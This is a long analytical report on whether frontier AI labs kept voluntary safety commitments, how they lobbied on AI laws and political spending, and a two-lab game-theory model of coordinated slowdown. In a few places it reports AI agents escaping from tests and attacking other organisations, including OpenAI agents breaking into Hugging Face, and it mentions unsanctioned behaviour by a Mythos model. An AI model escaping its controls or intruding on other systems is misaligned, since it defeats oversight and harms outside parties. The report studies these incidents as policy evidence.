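It is harder to check whether companies kept the promise they made at Bletchley Park in November 2023, because nobody published its text. The chair's record of the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten industry participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They and the governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The record also states that tests for the most dangerous capabilities should take place both before and after release. It contains no commitment by any company to give anyone a particular model by a particular date.

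The UK government described a firmer commitment, announcing that external safety testing would no longer be a matter for the companies alone. By February 2024 the government and the companies were disagreeing in public about what this meant. China Daily reported that people close to the companies had told the *Financial Times* that the labs had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of the tests. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI, later renamed the AI Security Institute), answered that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released".

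In late April, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their models for testing before release had yet to do so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated the finding. The following month, AISI said that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, because if only one of the four developers had kept its promise, we would expect AISI to have tested one model. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of British MPs concluded that some developers had broken the Bletchley agreement by refusing to open their models, and asked the next government to name those developers and publish their excuses.

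Whether the labs broke a promise depends on whether the promise was the published text or the understanding Hogarth described. No company violated the text, because it required nothing specific. If Hogarth described the understanding correctly, three companies failed to honour it for about six months. An international agreement without explicit deadlines would let a lab delay and say it had never agreed to act sooner.

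Government access to the labs' models did improve. By November 2024, AISI had tested 16 models (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), though not necessarily all before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US government's AI testing centre in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

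Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The centre's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. That is considerably more than the labs had promised in writing at Bletchley. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was still urging Meta to join.

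The agreements provide for testing and lead to "voluntary product improvements", in the centre's words, but a lab can release a model whatever the testers think of it. Outsiders also now have difficulty telling whether companies are cooperating. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its testing framework in August but kept it confidential, and that companies need not publish the results or reveal whether they took part. Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

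In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office. So even a complete list of tests would leave some doubt about how freely the testers could speak.

Britain's access to new models became less reliable in the autumn of 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI had recently published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by an earlier Mythos model, but there is no evidence that this was the reason. The institute's director told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra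 before releasing it the previous week.

Three weeks later, the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share their newest models with the British until American officials had finished their own tests (Politico, via ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A lab can therefore fail to keep an international promise at its own government's request. That should count less against the lab, but the foreign tester still doesn't get the model.

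### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

These pledges were more precise than the earlier ones. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep the risk below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, this is close to agreeing to obey an order to stop, but the company itself sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether to stop.

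Signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed in Seoul, so they had nothing new to do to keep this promise. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu still had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not. Being on the list does not show that a framework was published on time.

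Ten of the 16 labs kept their promise, including every American frontier lab, which is a reasonable result given that there was no penalty for breaking it. Zhipu and Mistral were not among the ten, and their absence matters more than you would expect from their size because both publish open weights.

The best-known complaint about the Seoul pledges concerns Google, which did publish a framework. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the safety testing report that usually accompanies a frontier model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that critics thought this also broke promises to the US government. Google published a six-page summary about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. It had called the March release a preview, although the public could use it.

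That August, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now carries 63 of their signatures, alleges that the company broke its Seoul promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models. The signatories complained that the summary gave little detail on outside testing and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether AISI had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had been among the testers, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

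Google can defend its timing, because the Seoul text requires public reporting but sets no deadline. Its record on disclosure is harder to defend. The company had promised to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and could have done so in a single sentence in March. It provided one only after five months and a letter from Parliament, and the delay is hard to attribute to cost or commercial secrecy.

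Other labs got around similar promises in different ways. Nolan reports that Meta's account of its Llama 4 model had about as little detail as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That may have been fair, since other OpenAI models outperformed it on many tests. But a company that decides which of its models a promise covers can limit how often it has to keep the promise.

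### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

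Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and so would an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

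Zuckerberg and Huang signed despite having strongly objected to calls for a slowdown, and even Musk accepted an outside auditor. One explanation is that the accord contains nothing they had objected to. It provides for no slowdown and no government veto over releases. The signatories also kept control of the details. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves.

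The accord also had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates below come from the White House statement, and the last column is an estimate of how much an outsider could verify.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What outsiders could see |
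|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company has announced a team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
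| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | That the committee met |

None of these dates had arrived by early December, so there is no result to report. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, meet its deadline and still have no audit a year later. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker still, because the companies promised only to "aim" for it.

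Better evidence would be a contract that lets the auditor publish its findings and stops the lab from dismissing it for doing so.

### Promises that the labs rewrote

Google was accused of failing to keep a promise it had not changed. OpenAI and Anthropic each changed a promise while it was in force. Those cases are harder to classify as kept or broken, because the Seoul commitments let a company change its approach if it publicly explains why.

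OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among frontier developers, within a broader update based on its own testing and advice from outside experts. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

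The clause has a sensible argument behind it. Once a model that can help someone make a weapon is freely available, tight restrictions on a second such model protect nobody and only drive away OpenAI's customers. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from what the model does by itself, because a second poorly controlled system adds to the danger.

The clause could also lower standards across the industry if other labs copied it. Suppose four labs have safeguards rated 10 on some agreed scale, and a fifth releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. The four could all drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fifth. The least careful lab would then set the standard, unless each lab applied the test of overall risk strictly to itself. At OpenAI, the leadership decides whether that test is met, with advice from an internal safety group. To its credit, OpenAI has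 promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least find out.

Anthropic made the larger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This was one of the few promises by any lab that could have stopped the lab's own work regardless of what rivals did.

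Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved harder than expected, government regulation had moved slowly, and a single company could hardly achieve the protections required at the highest levels alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It includes a plan for safety work, regular risk reports, some with outside review, and an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". By June, when the company described the conditions for a pause, it was arguing openly against pausing alone.

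Anthropic had carried out expensive parts of the old policy. It activated the stricter protections for its third safety level in May 2025, and it was the only one of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues credited with a programme against insider threats. There is also a case for judging a revision on its merits, because companies will learn to promise less if critics treat every change as a betrayal, and because a rule that no company can follow does not make anyone safer.

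But the reasons Anthropic gave were mostly foreseeable in 2023, when nobody had good tests for dangerous capabilities and competitors were already racing. A promise to pause is meant to hold when pausing becomes awkward, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were approaching the levels at which it might have mattered. Anthropic was open about the change, unlike OpenAI when it left the Charter's promise out of its new principles, but openness does not restore the commitment.

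Anthropic has continued to revise its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy first has to establish which version applied at the time of the conduct in question.

### Which promises the labs keep

The labs have usually kept promises that took little effort, had deadlines and produced visible results. For example, they published frameworks, described what their models could do and joined consortia. They were worse at keeping promises that would have revealed details of their security, delayed an important launch or stopped a training run.

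Promises that are easy to keep also tend to be the visible ones, so it is hard to tell whether difficulty or visibility matters more. Anthropic's pledge to pause was both hard to keep and public. Anthropic gave it up openly, which suggests that publicity alone will not hold a lab to a difficult promise. However, that is only one case, and Anthropic's stricter protections of 2025 suggest the opposite.

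Government testing is also a partial exception to the pattern. It takes time and exposes unreleased models to outsiders, yet the labs have submitted to dozens of evaluations in the United States. The labs benefit because government experts find flaws in their models, and they keep the final decision on release. An international body could probably expect the labs to submit models for testing if their home government agreed, but it shouldn't assume that they would also wait for permission to release them.

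Publishing a framework does not show that a lab is keeping its promises. In July 2025 an MP asked the British government whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister replied that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed the framework that Google had recently published. She did not say whether the release had met the commitments. A framework sets out what a company should do when a model becomes dangerous, so outsiders can judge compliance only by what the company then does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the useful evidence would have been OpenAI's own decision on whether its models had reached the "critical" level, and its reasons.

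An international body that relied on voluntary commitments would probably collect a good set of documents and some useful test results. To get more, it would need fixed dates, inspectors with access inside the companies, and a rule that a lab cannot loosen its commitments without the body's consent. That rule matters because both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will revise a safety promise when keeping it puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

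## Whether their lobbying matched their calls

An AI law would constrain the labs in much the same way as an international body would, because outsiders would write the rules and could punish anyone who broke them. What the labs ask of legislators is therefore good evidence of what they would ask of the people drafting a treaty.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and it places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents that Time obtained from the European Commission, the EU's executive, through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. They worried that the law would treat all general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, as high-risk and impose strict duties on transparency,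 traceability and human oversight.

That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, saying the Act's labelling rules would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and the freedom to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

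OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. This result can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on these makers.

Perrigo contrasted this lobbying with Altman's calls for global regulation, but the dates only partly support the contrast. OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. A spokesperson told Time that European policymakers had asked for the company's comments. The white paper is also fairly consistent with the founders' May 2023 proposal, in which they called for strict control of future systems and very little control of existing ones.

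Altman's own remarks that May are harder to defend. He proposed an international authority, but he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said that the company had no plans to leave. The Act was not yet law, but it was the closest thing to a binding international rule on AI, since it would apply in 27 countries.

### Four companies and one California bill

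California's Senate Bill 1047 proposed much of what OpenAI's founders had asked for in 2023, but for only one state. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used about ten times the computing power of any model at the time. Developers could not use or release such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would check developers from 2028. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors and adjust the computing threshold, and the attorney general could sue.

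OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August. The company wanted federal policies "rather than state ones", arguing that federal agencies better understood national security dangers such as biological weapons and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected mostly to who would enforce the rules rather than to what they required.

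OpenAI's preference for federal law would be more convincing if it had been backing a federal law of similar strength. It named three bills in Congress that it supported, which it said would back the government's AI Safety Institute, give researchers access to AI resources and support AI education. It mentioned no duty that any of them would place on a lab. It also pointed out that the Biden administration had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, using non-binding international agreements as part of its case against a binding state law.

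The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google warned the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta told Wiener in June that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests he had in mind and that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. A month earlier, in Seoul, Meta had promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and stay below them. A company can reasonably promise to try something without wanting a court to judge it, but if nobody could yet measure the risk, the Seoul promise meant much less than it appeared to.

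Anthropic's position was the most complicated. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only if lawmakers made a long list of changes. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it wanted to drop the proposed agency and let each company decide what its safety plan contained. Before any harm occurred, enforcement would be limited mainly to companies that failed to follow their plans or lied about them, with an exception for imminent catastrophes. If a poor plan contributed to a disaster, the company would share the liability. Anthropic also wanted companies to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

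Anthropic argued from experience. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and its first use on a real product still revealed many ambiguities. A new agency with no experience of building models, it argued, might well choose the wrong rules and lock them in. The alternative, liability, is weak because it deters a company only from disasters that leave the company solvent and a court able to hear the case. It may not deter companies at all from risking loss of control over AI, the danger the labs now cite when they ask for a way to slow down.

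Lawmakers made many of the changes, including dropping the agency. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day as OpenAI's letter to Wiener. Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after helping to remove the agency. Anyone drafting rules for an international body should expect similar requests, because inspections and stop orders are useful only if they come before the harm. In Anthropic's favour, it predicted in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years. In June 2026, less than two years later, Amodei proposed giving government the power to block releases.

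### How OpenAI changed its mind about state laws

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was milder. It required large developers to report on their safety practices but did not make them liable for harm, as *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* explains. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before it became law. The company still preferred federal rules but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI had recently told Newsom that labs should have to comply only with federal standards.

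By June 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI had changed its position. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) treated that law, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as foundations for a federal framework. In September, Lehane urged states to keep acting until Congress did, and called the approach "reverse federalism". Two years earlier, OpenAI had described a patchwork of state laws as a threat to American leadership.

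Two of the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September deal with independent assessors and auditors, similar to those SB 1047 would have required. The third protects children who use companion chatbots, and the fourth requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous orders. OpenAI had not backed all four before, so its position had changed considerably since 2024, but it endorsed them only after they had passed the legislature.

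### The EU code of practice

The EU offered developers an easier choice in July 2025, when it published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code describes how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of general-purpose models, and a third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few that build the most advanced ones.

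The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). No major Chinese developer is on the list.

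Signing the code required less than it might seem, because the Act applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code. Other companies must demonstrate it by other means and may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The Commission also promised to treat companies as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement the full code.

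OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept an international body, since signing was probably less burdensome than refusing. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence that it would reject one, because refusing invited extra scrutiny. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but rejected those on transparency and copyright, so its main objection to European rules was evidently not about safety.

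### Europe's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to models to test them, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* adds that the EU can cut a company off from the European market, and that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people.

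These powers extend through inspection on the ladder of participation and into part of the step above it, since the EU can remove a product from sale. The frontier labs have accepted these powers in the sense that they still do business in Europe.

The office used its powers within a month. By 1 September it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these companies had not published the required summaries of their training data. The office separately questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name them.

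In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, and both companies replied. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

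The dispute is over whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not cover testing itself but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. An international body that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would need authority over this internal work.

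### Political money

The labs' executives and investors have also tried to influence who writes American law. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot donate to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million (Moore, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, 2025). By February 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers had contributed $50 million (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). The network supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation, often with advertisements that do not mention AI.

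Anthropic backed the other side, pledging $20 million in February to Public First, which supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. That is a small sum for a company that raised $65 billion from investors a few months later, but Anthropic pledged it to help elect people likely to regulate the company itself. Meta announced $65 million for two groups of its own that would work on state elections.

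The two networks' largest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. They spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost in June, the same month that OpenAI praised his law as a foundation for federal rules.

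OpenAI denies that it was playing both sides. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, the company said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs the network nor has visibility into its operations. It wanted people to judge its views by what it says and does publicly.

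That distinction is fair when applied to the money, but Brockman is a senior figure at OpenAI. He co-wrote its 2023 proposal for an international authority with two others, and he signed the White House accord for the company in September 2026. He might want both a global regulator for superintelligence and a Congress that keeps the states out of AI policy. But an AI treaty would probably need Congress to turn it into American law, and the network has made it riskier for politicians to write strict AI laws.

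The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report that in September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the elections, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. If politicians conclude that the money can't defeat them, it will have less influence on what Congress does next.

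The table compares the four companies' records.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) | Election money (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | None from the company; its president helped fund Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Asked for a weaker bill, then gave it cautious support | Signed | $20 million pledged to Public First |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | A company committee that gives to both parties |
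| Meta | Opposed | Refused | $65 million for its own groups |

### The argument that the calls are self-serving

A company can gain from calling for global rules whether or not it believes in them. Critics of the labs describe three such gains, and each would lead a lab to behave differently if an international body were set up.

One is protection from competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said nobody disputed the need for guardrails, only "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google. Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere competes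 with all three. But Cohere also signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, which suggests that he doesn't oppose all regulation.

Supporting a worldwide authority can also help a lab delay regulation. The authority might take a decade to negotiate, so supporting it places few demands on the lab now and gives it an argument against laws that could bind it next year. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 fits this pattern better than anything else the labs have written.

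The third explanation is publicity. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, applies this explanation to Anthropic's June offer. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, published the offer on 4 June and released two powerful new models on 9 June. The paper notes that Anthropic's evidence of danger, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, also advertised its technical lead to investors. The paper adds that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

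The 2023 letter also called for a pause that was verifiable and included all key actors, much the same conditions Anthropic set in 2026. This makes the point about the letter stronger than it first appears. Amodei could answer that the danger was more distant in 2023 because AI was not yet writing most of his company's code.

The argument from timing is weaker. A real pause would hold back the products that investors were paying for, so Anthropic's offer could raise the share price only if investors expected no pause to happen. The researchers also count too much as marketing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Defense Department. President Trump then told federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's products, though the National Security Agency reportedly kept using the company's Mythos model. Anthropic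 put the cost at billions of dollars in revenue. The researchers treat the refusal as brand-building too, but if both profitable and costly behaviour count as marketing, no evidence could show that a company was sincere.

### How the labs' defenders reply

One reply to the charge of capture is that the rules the labs support would spare small companies. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced labs. These limits protect start-ups, but they do less for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. If compliance cost $10 million per model, it would add 1% to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train, but almost 7% to one that takes $150 million. Cohere might face the larger increase if it aimed for the frontier, which may be why Gomez cares so much about who writes the rules.

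The labs' support for binding law is better evidence against the charge of delay. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei has proposed a law that would let the government block his company's releases. For OpenAI, the evidence is its 2026 endorsements and Lehane's call for mandatory federal rules. But support for a law counts for less when the law mostly requires what the lab already does, as SB 53 did for Anthropic.

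The labs' leaders were also worried about AI before they had much to sell. Hassabis endorsed the Asilomar Principles of 2017, which warned of catastrophic risks and an arms race, and OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018. The 2023 statement on extinction, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, is weaker evidence because ChatGPT was already a commercial success. The earlier warnings make it unlikely that the leaders made up their fear for marketing. They don't show that any particular proposal is free of self-interest, since people who sincerely fear a technology may still prefer rules that favour their own company.

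### How to tell the explanations apart

A lab's motive matters because some selfish motives would lead it to join. A lab that wanted protection from competitors would join an international body early and try to write its rules. One that wanted delay would praise the body until it was about to gain real powers, then object to the details. A lab that wanted publicity would lose interest once press coverage faded.

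The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning should provide evidence about regulatory capture. If the three companies want protection from competitors, they will probably keep control of the tests, favour requirements with high fixed costs, and leave companies such as Cohere and Mistral without a vote. If they give competitors real influence over the rules, their support for the body will be hard to explain as capture.

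Delay is easiest to detect when a binding bill has a good chance of passing and lawmakers can still change it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 at that stage. Lehane now expects OpenAI to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and wants Congress to act before it adjourns. If the company supported a bill that let officials stop a release, and did so before the bill's passage was certain, that would be good evidence that it had changed. The suspicion of delay would be justified if it found every strong bill flawed and backed only weak ones.

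If Anthropic's warnings were meant to sell shares, the company should warn less once it has sold them. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to investors. A plain warning in Anthropic's prospectus that it might stop developing its main product would therefore be stronger evidence of sincerity than a similar warning in its essays.

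The EU inquiries may provide evidence sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the most serious dangers now arise inside the labs, before release. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, each company will have to decide whether to argue that European law does not cover work done before release. They may have good legal grounds, and a company that wants oversight may still want to avoid a fine. But a lab that fought to keep regulators out of its internal testing would be resisting the kind of control that slowing AI research would require.

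## The condition that rivals must take part too

Most of the labs' offers to slow down depend on what their rivals do. In February, Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise to pause on its own, arguing that if only the careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

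A simple game helps to show when such a condition makes sense.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two equally advanced labs must each choose between slowing down and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the lab making the choice, counting money, influence and safety together. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
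|---|---|---|
| The lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| The lab races | 3 | 2 |

Both labs do best when both slow down, because each gains time for safety research and neither falls behind the other. If only one slows down, the other wins customers but understands its technology less well than if it had slowed down too.

Let p be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. A lab that is 60% confident that its rival will slow should race, because racing is worth 2.6 and slowing 2.4. At 70% it should slow, because slowing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. In this game it is sensible for a lab to ask for assurances that its rival will slow, and the lab will slow once it has them.

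If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from slowing for any p. Even a lab certain that its rival would slow would race, because 5 is better than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the labs' situation. Assurances are useless here because both labs would promise to slow and then break the promise, although they would be better off if both kept it.

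A penalty for cheating could make the agreement hold. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability d and it then faces a penalty F, racing alone is worth 5 − dF on average. Cheating on a rival that slows stops being profitable once the expected penalty, dF, reaches 1, so if inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must be at least 4. At exactly 1, a lab that is certain its rival will slow does equally well by slowing or racing. An expected penalty of 2 restores the payoffs of the first game, in which a lab needs to be only two-thirds confident that its rival will slow.

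Detection might deter cheating even without a formal penalty. If the honest lab starts racing again as soon as it discovers the cheating, the cheating lab gets a payoff of 2 instead of 5. Its average payoff is 5 − 3d, where d is the chance of detection, so cheating no longer has an advantage once d reaches one in three. But this ignores any head start the cheating lab keeps, which could be large if AI is speeding up its own development.

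A lab's ability to show that it has slowed also matters. In the original game, if one lab goes first and the other can see that it has really slowed, the second lab gets 4 if it slows too and 3 if it doesn't, so it slows. A lab that believed it was in that game, and could prove what it was doing, should therefore go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would get 5 by not slowing, so going first would only benefit the rival.

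### Which game the labs are playing

The value of racing alone probably differs from lab to lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that badly controlled AI could cause a catastrophe within a year, so he should put a low value on racing alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubts the warnings of doom and thinks a two-month lead is very valuable, which suggests he values racing alone more. If Meta would race regardless, Anthropic would know this and race too, even though it preferred a joint slowdown.

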